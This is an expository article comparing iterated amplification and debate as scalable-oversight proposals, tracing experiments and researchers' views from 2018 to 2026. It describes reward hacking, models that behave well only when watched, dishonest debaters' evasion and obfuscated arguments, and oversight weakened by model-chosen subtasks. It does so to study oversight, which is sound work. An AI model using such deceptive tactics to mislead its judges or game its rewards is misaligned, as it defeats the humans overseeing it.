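# Iterated amplification or debate: which approach to scalable oversight is more promising?

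## The two proposals of 2018 and how they work

Iterated amplification and debate are two proposals for scalable oversight, the field that looks for ways to give AI systems accurate feedback on work that people cannot judge unaided. A small group at OpenAI published both in 2018. The debate paper, led by Geoffrey Irving, came out in May. The amplification paper followed in October, led by Paul Christiano, who had been working on the idea for some years. Both proposals use the AI in its own training. In amplification, copies of a model help a person by answering parts of a hard question. In debate, two copies argue and a person decides which one won.

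Both proposals address a limit on human feedback. A developer can have people demonstrate a task for a model to imitate, or have people judge the model's attempts and turn their judgments into reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by which of these methods will work. People can label images, so a model can imitate them. They can't steer a simulated robot through a backflip joint by joint, but they can recognise a good backflip, so their judgments are enough. When an answer's flaws are too subtle for people to notice, training on their judgments rewards answers that look right, even if they are wrong.

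*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of work "beyond human scale". A government training an AI to set economic policy could wait to see how each policy turns out, but each data point would take years. It could instead reward something easier to measure, such as how satisfied people say they are, but a strong enough optimiser might then learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate the people giving the ratings. Gaining reward by exploiting errors in the grading instead of doing the task well is called reward hacking.

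### Iterated amplification

Amplification starts with a person, H, and a model, X, which at first answers at random. One cycle runs as follows.

1. H takes a question and writes a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers it. H writes another subquestion, and so on up to a fixed number.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts X so that it gives this final answer directly, without the steps in between.
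5. The improved X takes the place of the old one, and the cycle repeats.

The first three steps are the amplification, since H with several copies of X should do better than H or X alone. Step four is usually called distillation, so the scheme is also called "iterated distillation and amplification", or IDA.

In the early cycles the subanswers are useless, and H can correctly answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then combine them to answer slightly harder questions, X learns these too, and the range of questions widens. Christiano and colleagues argue that the gain per cycle can be small. If ten copies of X working together beat one copy by 10%, the combined answers are still worth learning from. Nobody has to write down what a good answer is, because the standard is implicit in how H splits questions and weighs the results. Their example is a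 choice between two designs for a city's transit system. H might ask about usefulness, cost and risk, and would have to judge how much money the convenience is worth. X would learn that value judgement along with the facts.

If step four worked perfectly, X would answer as H would with access to X, that inner X would answer the same way, and so on. Christiano calls this ideal HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is a tree of people, each of whom can put questions to people below them. A real model can only approximate it. Rafael Harth's *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* illustrates the gap with chess. An unlimited tree could play perfectly by assigning every possible continuation to someone, but a trained model has to compress that work into a quick reply, which is impossible for some tasks. The scheme therefore works only if the tree gives good answers and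 each round of training preserves what made them good.

Whether the tree gives good answers depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, the idea that hard thinking can be split into small pieces, each done by someone who sees only that piece. Ought, a research organisation that later ran experiments on the hypothesis, introduces it with a thought experiment on its project page *Factored Cognition*. Suppose you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question about a branch of physics you have never heard of. You will probably fail. Now suppose you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each with 15 minutes of its own, and that each copy can delegate to 100 more. Which questions could you now answer, and which would remain too hard however many copies you added? If one person needs a month to understand the physics, adding more copies with 15 minutes each may not help.

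The 2018 experiments left that question alone. Christiano and colleagues trained a model on five algorithmic tasks:

- applying a permutation of 64 elements up to 63 times over
- working out the value of a variable from a list of 64 assignments
- summing a function over all inputs that match a pattern
- finding the distance between two points in a directed graph
- finding which labelled tree in a forest a given point belongs to

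A hard-coded algorithm took the place of H. To apply a permutation 40 times, for example, it queried X for the result of 20 applications, then for the result of 20 more starting from there. A second model learned to imitate this splitting and combining and produced most of the training data, so the algorithm, which stood in for an expensive human, was needed less often.

Compared with ordinary supervised learning on correct answers, amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, and it needed about twice the computation per question. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification called the splitting algorithm between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task. The training loop was therefore stable on these tasks, since X could learn from a target built out of X itself without its errors growing out of control. The experiments did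 not test the harder half of the proposal. A permutation comes with a known way to split it, and the paper acknowledges that its experiments shed no light on whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, also described the idea as in its very early stages.

### Debate

Irving came to debate through amplification. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), he recalled a chain of ideas that had struck him as ridiculous. If people could not judge a model's answers, a second module would be trained to explain them, and if those explanations were too hard, a third would be trained to explain the explanations. Then DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo showed how strong machine learning could become at a two-player game. The chain becomes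 such a game if the second module looks for flaws in the answer and the third looks for flaws in the second's criticisms.

In debate, two agents see the same question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making brief statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both agents can be copies of one model trained by self-play. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use the opening answer, since an agent that expects a debate should open with an answer it can defend.

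Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer, and the judge is inclined to agree with him. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not thought of, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents follow one line of argument, without listing every consideration for and against each place, until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind. An agent that changes its answer partway through, for example to Hawaii, loses.

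The debate proposal depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, so training agents to win also trains them to be honest; otherwise, it trains them to be skilled persuaders. The paper treats whether the claim holds as an empirical question about people, and lists many ways debate could go wrong. Judges may stick to what they already believed. A debate can run so long that the judge follows each step but loses track of the whole argument. Training might also go in circles if both agents become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to the first agent that starts lying again.

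In favour of the design they offer an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. Now let one model propose a solution x for H to check. H can settle any question of the form "is there an x such that H(q, x) accepts?", and these make up NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. This is where direct judging stops. Add an opponent and the form becomes

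∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

or in words: Alice has a statement x such that, whatever y Bob replies, H still rules for her. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play answers every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and as much time as it likes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE to be far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

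Counting primes shows how debate can let a weak judge settle a question it couldn't answer alone. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob picks again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. If Alice's counts are correct from the start, Bob cannot win.

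The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and the judge never errs, and Irving and colleagues call the argument only an analogy. They also could not close a gap in it that appears when the debate is about a random process. Alice can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the overall outcome is extremely improbable, and Bob cannot point to any single false step.

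Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue, so the first test of debate used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier trained to recognise a digit from 4 or 6 of its non-black pixels, picked at random. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. The liar was counted as winning an image if it could win with any of the nine false digits.

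| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar free to change digit | Honest wins, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with 6 pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with 4. Much of the gain came from making the liar name a digit in advance and stick to it, as the middle column shows. OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the intuition that an image is more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie.

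That is the central claim on a small scale, but the set-up helped considerably. Every revealed pixel was guaranteed to be accurate, whereas a sentence can be false, vague or irrelevant. The debaters were also search procedures that had full access to the judge and tried 10,000 continuations per move, so they played closer to ideally than a trained model probably would. The authors also tried a verbal version among themselves, in which two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog and could each reveal one pixel. The honest side tended to win, though they kept no formal results.

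### One question, both ways

Take a 1,000-page report on industrial accidents and ask how many injuries it records.

Under amplification, the person at the top splits the report into ten parts of 100 pages and asks for a count of each. The person who gets a part splits it into ten sections of 10 pages, and the person who gets a section splits it into single pages. The full tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 nodes, of which 1,000 each count the injuries on one page and the other 111 each add up ten numbers. This tree is the ideal, HCH cut off at three levels of splitting. Training never builds the whole tree, because each step performs only one split and the current model answers the ten parts from what it has already learned. The finished model takes in the report and gives a number.

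Under debate, Alice says the total is 412 and gives a subtotal for each of the ten parts. Bob disputes the figure for pages 601 to 700. Alice breaks it into ten smaller subtotals, and Bob disputes the one for pages 631 to 640. She then gives a figure for each of those pages, and Bob disputes page 634. The judge checks the three sums and reads only that page out of 1,000. If 412 is wrong and the sums add up, at least one subtotal at every level must be wrong, so Bob always has an error to dispute. An honest Alice with the right total can defend it whichever page he picks. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving said that a debate transcript corresponds to a single path through the amplification tree, and that the path is informative because an opponent chose it as the most damaging one available.

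Some questions need an even shorter debate. If the dispute is whether the report mentions a death anywhere, Bob can name the page in his first reply. A person who splits each question into ten still needs three levels to reach that page, and more as the report gets longer.

Debate works only if Bob knows where to look. In Irving's example, one debater claims that there are no black swans, when exactly one exists. If the opponent is too weak to find it, the false claim wins and the judge doesn't notice the error. Later trials with human debaters revealed a worse version of this problem, the obfuscated argument, in which a long case contains a flaw that neither side can locate. Amplification needs no opponent, but the answers it combines must be right. If each of the thousand page counts independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all are correct is only about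 37%.

### The authors' own comparison

Irving and colleagues considered the two schemes close relatives. In theory both can solve the problems in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists can define through games of polynomial length, as in debate, or through recursion of polynomial depth, as in amplification. The schemes differ mainly in who chooses the subquestions. In the basic form of amplification a person chooses them, and anything that person overlooks can affect the whole tree of subquestions. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving gives the example of a group that assesses job applicants and never thinks to ask whether a name that sounds black or white is swaying its judgment, so every subquestion inherits the bias. In debate, a debater who stands to win by exposing the bias has a reason to bring it up.

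In the forum thread on *AI Safety via Debate*, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes on AI alignment, asked for the practical pros and cons of debate and amplification. He suspected that the two were about equally difficult and would tend to fail for the same reasons. Irving replied that it was too early to distinguish them in practice, then named one advantage for each. Debate can work with shorter arguments, because a fixed number of steps may be enough where an amplification tree must deepen with the logarithm of the number of possibilities, as with the death buried in the accident report. Amplification seems less adversarial, because its simplest version trains X to match an answer and doesn't reward X for misleading a human.

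He added that neither he nor Christiano was happy to rely heavily on this second advantage, because it supports only a weaker kind of safety argument. A training objective may have many solutions that score as well as possible, called "global minima", and the strongest argument would show that none of them is dangerous. Anyone who relies on supervised learning being gentle is arguing only that training will happen not to find the dangerous ones.

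Christiano's follow-ups in the thread weaken the advantage further. He wrote that matching an expert exactly is usually harder than doing the expert's task, and that a near match may miss what mattered, as when a robot copies a grasping movement almost perfectly but fails to pick up the glass. He therefore expected amplification to end up using reinforcement learning as well, with X producing two answers and a person choosing the better one after asking X some subquestions. This procedure is already very close to debate. Supervised amplification can even reproduce reinforcement learning by accident, if the person splits a task into "try it a few times and keep the best attempt".

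Christiano liked debate mainly for how it steers training. An error deep inside an amplification tree may sit on a branch that training never visits, while a debater who gains from exposing the error will lead the judge to it. Dai worried that if one debater's case rests on many weak pieces of evidence, some of the estimates will be overconfident by chance, and the opponent can attack only the worst one. Short debates could also favour answers that are easy to defend briefly. For example, defending a program's speed takes one sentence while defending its architecture takes many, so the agents might learn to write fast programs with poor architecture. Christiano was fairly optimistic about fixing the first problem. Irving granted the second, but said one could equally call it a bias towards answers that people can be confident of.

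In November 2018, DeepMind published an alternative called recursive reward modeling. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a process in which people train an agent on their own judgments, then use it to help them judge the next, more capable agent. To train a system that writes fantasy novels, for example, they would first train assistants to summarise the plot, follow the characters and check the prose. The paper classes the method as a form of iterated amplification in which the helpers assist with evaluating an answer rather than producing it. The paper leaves open whether one agent's small mistakes grow into larger ones in the next.

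## Iterated amplification in experiments and in its author's view, 2018 to 2026

In spring 2018, some months before the amplification paper came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained why he thought the scheme would fail. In the version Christiano had described to him, each worker in the tree lives for one day, passes messages to other workers and has no picture of the whole. Yudkowsky compared this to training good people to operate the parts of a computer by hand. He argued that their goodness would not affect what the program does, because none of them understands it.

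His test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that nobody could invent without a real grasp of calculus. Suppose the workers start the day knowing arithmetic and have reached algebra by the evening. They might never invent the method, however many of them there are, in which case the tree isn't capable enough. Or they might invent it because together they are carrying out the steps of some cleverer program, but then no worker can tell whether that program has good aims, so there is no reason to trust the tree.

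Yudkowsky's other main objection was to the copying step, because copying a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. Reproducing a great Go player's style well enough to fool scholars, for example, is harder than beating him. The imitator would therefore have to be dangerously capable before the scheme had made anything safe. A looser copy would lose the guarantee that made Yudkowsky like the idea of imitation, which is that an exact copy of a trustworthy person is trustworthy too. Training on results doesn't give that guarantee, because a developer can check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube but can't easily check that it does nothing else.

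Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He also wasn't claiming that every system built from aligned parts is aligned. He thought harm came from particular optimisation pressures, so he wanted to start with weak agents free of those pressures, combine the agents in ways that added none, and repeat. To deal with imperfect copies, he also needed an overseer that could inspect a weaker model's reasoning and a way to find the rare situations in which a model would behave badly. He called both problems hard and said that proof that either was impossible to solve would largely convince him his approach was doomed. He thought small pieces could add up to a capable whole, since even people who each had little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He hoped to settle their disagreement on this point by trying simple tasks on which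 the two of them expected different results.

### Feedback and goals

The tools Christiano needed matter because good feedback doesn't determine which goals a model ends up with. Hubinger (2020) made this a separate test in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. A proposal achieves outer alignment if people would like a model that really pursued its training objective, and inner alignment if training produces such a model. If people are always watching during training, a model that behaves well only when its inputs suggest it is being watched gets the same high marks as an honest model, however good the marking is.

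Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, added two tests. Training competitiveness is whether a leading developer could train a system this way without losing its lead, and performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI. He gave no scores, but his assessments of amplification by imitation and of debate can be compared.

| Criterion | Amplification by imitation | Debate |
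|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Depends on HCH, which contains only people, so there is some hope of controlling it | Depends on whether honest, helpful arguments win, which is "a very open question" |
| Inner alignment | An overseer must catch deception before the model learns to hide it | Debaters must learn to expose deception in each other, though one of them has to argue for a position it doesn't believe |
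| Training competitiveness | Probably good for reasoning, poor for tasks such as fine motor control | Self-play worked for Go and StarCraft, but here a human judge limits the amount of data |
| Performance competitiveness | Fails if hard problems need flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce | Very strong in theory, perhaps little different in practice |

The outer alignment row favours amplification only when the model is trained by imitation. Christiano expected to need reinforcement learning, and Hubinger found that this changes the ideal the scheme approaches. The tree of people becomes a tree that also contains models at every level, trained to win the approval of whoever consults them. Hubinger thought it would be quite difficult to produce a guarantee about such a tree, since the models might game the approval, so the version Christiano considered practical had the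 weaker safety argument.

Hubinger's inner alignment proposals for both amplification and debate rely on transparency tools, which inspect what happens inside a network. Debate has an additional difficulty because debaters need examples of deceptive models to learn to catch them, and the developer is trying not to create such models.

### Ought's trials with people

Ought began testing factored cognition on people in autumn 2018. In its relay trials, a programmer spent ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, then handed notes and code to someone new, who also had ten minutes. Goldhaber and Evans (2020), in *Solving math problems by relay*, report that 103 volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. The teams averaged 72 minutes per problem, within the 20 to 90 minutes that one person working alone would have needed.

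The longest chain ran to 41 players, and one wrong line of code survived to the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts and spending the whole turn reading it. Turns went best when the previous player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that could be done without understanding the full puzzle.

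In its progress report that December, Ought (2018) did not blame decomposition for these results, because some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either, and newcomers took several turns to learn to do work the next player could build on instead of rushing to the answer. Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions in which 7 to 10 people, mostly from AI research organisations, split up reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. In most sessions each person had 90 seconds per piece. Questions that take one reader 5 to 10 minutes needed at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought thought the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, and concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

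In March 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers piece by piece to having them evaluate answers piece by piece. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. If experts or trained models can already produce good answers, there is no need to recreate their ability by breaking the work into pieces. The trees of subtasks that produced answers to interesting questions had also grown extremely large.

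The new trials looked much like debate. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide what a music critic thought of an album. Two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead the judge, had read the whole review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to another judge, who also had to choose between an honest answer and a misleading one. These trees of questions grew too. One was still unfinished after more than two months, though 22 people had worked through 195 assignments. Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but the strategies players found mostly suited that one game.

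The next trial, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), was the best measured. Ought had staff read film reviews by Roger Ebert and write true and false claims about them. They supported each claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second person added quotations meant to undermine it. Judges saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step in its argument tree passed. Ought analysed 49 trees and 2,722 judgments.

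| What the judges were given | Accuracy | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 69% | 42% | 91% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right for 25 of the 49 trees, or 51%. The judges did better, but Ought chose the cut-offs in the table after seeing the data, and other cut-offs gave accuracies as low as 55% for the full trees. The results also don't establish that the extra layer of subclaims helped.

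Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought looked into why. At one typical cut-off, they accepted nine false claims. In eight, they had overlooked that crucial evidence was missing, and in eight the individual steps were still too complicated. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. The full review made it clear that the critic was mocking immature adults, but no short quotation did. The judges also rejected twelve true claims, half of them because the evidence was too indirect to fit into a small tree. Ought proposed rebuttals that could include explanations, simpler steps and larger trees.

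The relay trials provide little evidence for or against decomposition itself. The players were strangers with mixed skills and ten minutes each, and they worked in a chain, while amplification uses a tree. Researchers sympathetic to amplification had never expected a few unaided people to solve hard textbook problems this way. They were counting on far larger trees with much of the work automated. The film reviews are more troubling for decomposition. Practice might make judges more consistent, but it can't supply context that the quotations leave out. Ought expected larger trees to restore that context, though its own previous trials had shown how quickly trees become unmanageable. Nobody ran the larger version, which might have settled the matter. On the forum where Evans had announced the study, Wei Dai wrote that the published results were not very conclusive and asked what had happened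 to the experiments.

Ought went on to build Elicit, an AI research assistant for people who read scientific papers. Ought kept using decomposition there, but models now did the subtasks. For instance, the system took several smaller steps to work out from a clinical trial report what placebo the patients had received. A person could inspect each step, find the one that went wrong and split it further. Decomposition worked better than the simpler methods Ought compared it with.

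### What language models changed

Language models removed the shortage of workers that had held back Ought's trials. In an early test by EleutherAI, a group that does open AI research, GPT-3 could do toy arithmetic tasks when they were split into pieces, but not in one go.

In 2021, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then combined those summaries into summaries of longer stretches, until one summary covered the book. People could judge each combined summary against the shorter ones it was based on, so they could give feedback without reading the whole book. For about 5% of books, the model's summaries matched human-written ones. This came much closer to amplification than the 2018 algorithmic tasks had, because people were supervising work on real texts through a tree of smaller tasks. But there is an obvious way to split a book,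 and the trained model still had to work through the tree for each new one. It had not learned to produce the final summary in one step, as distillation would require.

That missing step distinguishes amplification from ordinary decomposition. Someone who splits a task among models just to get it done only needs to check whether the result is better. Amplification also trains a new model on the result, so the new model can learn any mistake that the people in the tree miss. Even if every answer were perfect, Hubinger's question about the new model's goals would remain open. The success of Elicit's method is evidence that splitting helps with reading clinical trials, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a chain of models trained this way would stay trustworthy.

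Splitting questions into subtasks can also weaken oversight. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, which included deceptive conversations and unsafe plans by AI agents. In one condition, Google's Gemini divided each question into subtasks. It answered those where its confidence was high and left the rest to people, who could also edit its answers. Three people answered each item, and the most common answer counted.

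Accuracy rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with help. However, on the items that Gemini got wrong alone, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. An overseer is most useful on these items, and people were now correcting fewer of the model's mistakes. For detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy dropped from 89.7% to 84.9%, while people judged safe plans more accurately than before.

People may have caught fewer errors because the model did most of the work that the 2018 scheme gave to a person, which was to choose the subquestions and weigh the answers. The subtasks people received therefore already reflected the model's view of the problem. On one set of questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its work. Shi and colleagues had foreseen a related danger, that a person working on fragments may lose sight of what the evaluation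 is for and, for example, check each step of a plan for accuracy without asking whether the plan is safe. They had the model state the overall aim and explain why each subtask mattered, but people still caught fewer of its errors. The comparison does not prove that splitting the task caused the drop, and a design that hid the model's answers might do better.

### Christiano's changing view

Christiano's original case for amplification was partly about research strategy. The approach divided the problem of training an aligned AI into two that looked easier, amplification and distillation, though he warned that one of them would probably contain nearly all the difficulty. He and Irving also thought amplification and debate were so nearly equivalent that they would probably either both work or both fail. He was still relatively optimistic in 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with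 Paul Christiano*. Even if amplification was not the answer, he expected the work to reveal problems that any answer would have to solve.

Christiano left OpenAI around the start of 2021. In his *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session that spring, he said he left largely because he wanted to work on "more conceptual/theoretical issues in alignment". He gave himself roughly even odds of finding an algorithm that, on paper, looked as though it should just work for aligning powerful models. Most people around him thought he was unlikely to find one.

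In December, on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described amplification and debate as techniques he had "worked on in the past". He used the height of the Eiffel Tower to explain a limit he saw in amplification. Nobody can work out that number by splitting the question into simpler questions, so someone has to go and look. A model picks up a huge number of such facts from its training data, along with skills and associations that are harder to put into words. Amplification requires breaking a task into pieces the model can already do, and learning a new fact can't be broken down that way. A tree of people who have not seen the data may therefore be unable to check what the model knows. Christiano said the limit also applied to debate and recursive reward modeling.

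As one remedy, Christiano considered having the training process write a reference manual for the people in the tree. A manual would score well if people who trusted it could predict the data accurately. They would then know the tower's height and could decompose questions from there. But Christiano said "you're completely screwed" if the manual has to be in text, because a network has billions of parameters and much of what they encode gets far longer when written out. For example, an image classifier may have learned that a certain kind of curve usually belongs to a book.

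Christiano focused most on the mismatch between a model's concepts and human ones. A model might represent the world as atoms bouncing around, while people care about cats and happiness. Developers can train it to answer questions about cats by rewarding answers that people agree with, but it may then learn to report whether a person would say there is a cat, rather than whether there is one. If asked for a future full of happy people, such a model may only arrange for happy people to appear on camera. The Alignment Research Center, which he had founded that year, called the task of getting a model to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge". He hadn't given up on decomposition, and now imagined using it alongside a search for ways to translate the model's knowledge into human terms. None of the translation methods he had tried quite worked.

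Nearly five years later, Christiano was still looking for a method he could trust. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), introducing his interview *Paul Christiano*, summarised Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Better graders and fixes for reward hacking would help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope was that AI systems would work out a solution themselves while AI progress was accelerating. This estimate can't be compared directly with Christiano's even odds in 2021, which were about finding a method that looked right on paper. The time available had shrunk, though, and he now put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow down.

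## Human debate trials and the obfuscated arguments problem, 2019 to 2026

The central claim behind debate is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That claim is about people, so researchers could test it before any model could argue. Irving and Amanda Askell, a philosopher then at OpenAI, made this case in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Whether debate works depends on how judges reason and which biases they have, and only experiments can settle that. In these experiments, two people who know a subject stand in for the AI systems, and someone who doesn't know it acts as judge. If lying experts regularly beat honest ones, there is little reason to expect better from AI systems that know far more than their judges. Irving and Askell did not want to wait for better machine learning before starting this work. Much safety research then used video games and simple simulated worlds,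 but problems with human judgment might appear only when people discuss realistic questions in ordinary language.

Debate was also easier to test with people than amplification. Elizabeth Barnes, who ran OpenAI's trials, told Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP in 2021 that simulating an amplification tree with 30 nodes takes 30 people, because nobody may see more than their own part of the task. A debate needs only two debaters and a judge.

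### Barnes's trials at OpenAI

Barnes worked with Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang on human debate trials in the second half of 2019. In the first trials, debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and the team planned to show the transcripts to online workers and compare their accuracy with two baselines. When the workers rushed, the team recruited careful judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still failed, even when a judge spent about an hour on one. The team then set a stricter target: judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, and everyone involved should feel that lying was a real handicap (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020).

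Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require little mathematics but a firm grasp of concepts. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts; the level stays the same. The team wanted questions that would confuse smart judges but that the debaters understood thoroughly. It dropped a puzzle about slinkies because videos showed what the toy does but nobody on the team could explain why.

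Dishonest debaters won the early debates mostly by evasion. They ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or answered with a question of their own. Sometimes they framed the problem misleadingly and then made only true statements within that framing. The judge couldn't keep track of which objections still needed an answer.

The team therefore divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters gave two to four short claims and objected to each other's. The next round was about one disputed objection, and whoever won the last, narrowest round won the debate. This made evasion harder, but it also let debaters exploit ambiguity, because a claim cut off from its context can mean several things. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg"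 means the ice alone, but a larger displacement guarantees a spill only if it means the ice and the air together. The debater used whichever meaning supported the step being challenged.

The team responded with cross-examination, which lets an opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it wrote the claim. For example, the opponent can ask whether "the iceberg" includes the air, without revealing which step is under attack. If the copy always gives the same answer, the opponent attacks the step that this answer makes false, and if its answers vary, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so the human debaters had to tell each other in advance how they would answer, and went back to an earlier round if an answer was a surprise. In the idealised theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that computer scientists believe is larger.

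Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), list further tactics and the rules that the team wrote against them.

| Dishonest tactic | Rule change |
|---|---|
| Make true claims that together suggest something false | Let the opponent dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Keep returning to the same question so the debate never ends | Charge a debater a little of their score for choosing the next topic |
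| Claim 99.99% certainty when 98% is right, and look better 98% of the time | Score the stated probabilities instead of counting wins |

The charge in the second row relies on what the debaters know. An honest debater who knows where the error is can give up points several times on the way to it, because exposing it wins them back. A dishonest debater who challenges a sound argument loses points and has no error to find that would win them back.

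Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the trials. The team had given up statistical comparisons so that it could change the rules quickly. The trials are good evidence that unstructured debate between experts fails and that people can fix some of its failures, but they don't show how often an honest debater would win under the final rules.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

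Barnes and Christiano found that, despite every rule change, a dishonest debater could often construct an obfuscated argument, a long case with a flaw that neither side can locate.

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 independent steps, all of which must hold, and each is 99% likely to be sound. The chance that the whole argument is sound is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or about 37%, yet no single step looks wrong. Now suppose Bob knows that her conclusion is false, perhaps because he solved the problem another way. He knows that at least one step must fail, but the rules require him to say which. If there is only one flaw and he guesses, he finds it one time in a hundred. The other 99 times the judge examines a sound step and Alice wins. Paying to choose the topic doesn't help Bob, because he doesn't know what to choose.

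If the judge takes Bob's word that there is a flaw he can't find, a dishonest Bob can say the same about any long argument that an honest Alice makes. In both cases, Alice calls a complicated argument reliable, Bob insists that something in it is wrong, and any step the judge checks will almost certainly be fine. To tell the cases apart dependably, the judge has to check a large share of the steps, so the debate saves very little work.

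Such arguments are easy to construct in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false and that Bob can't settle either. She then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, because "if A, then F" is false only when A is true. Alice can split each of these statements in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After seven rounds of splitting, her argument for F consists of 128 statements, of which exactly one is false, and Bob has less than a 1% chance of guessing which.

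Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A liar who says it has no prime factors can pick a number X and claim that there are no factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but being able to tell which one reliably, for every X, would amount to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular trick to work in a real debate, because the honest debater can prove that the number is composite with a standard test, and could probably convince the judge that an error in that short proof would be much easier to find than the factors.

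The team found no such way around the problem in its physics questions. It believed it could build an obfuscated argument for every question it had studied, and the honest arguments looked much like the obfuscated ones. One honest argument had about 30 parts with less than half of it written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, which is a lot to ask of someone who doesn't know physics. The debaters sometimes felt that an approach was suspiciously messy, but that feeling came from having solved many problems, and they couldn't turn it into an argument a layperson could check.

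Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown in experiments that people can win debates with obfuscated arguments. Team members had written some themselves and judged that a practised debater could produce them. Barnes still thought the problem made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping". In a forum discussion, Irving wrote that later oversight experiments had too little statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments, so the lack of such arguments in their results is not reassuring.

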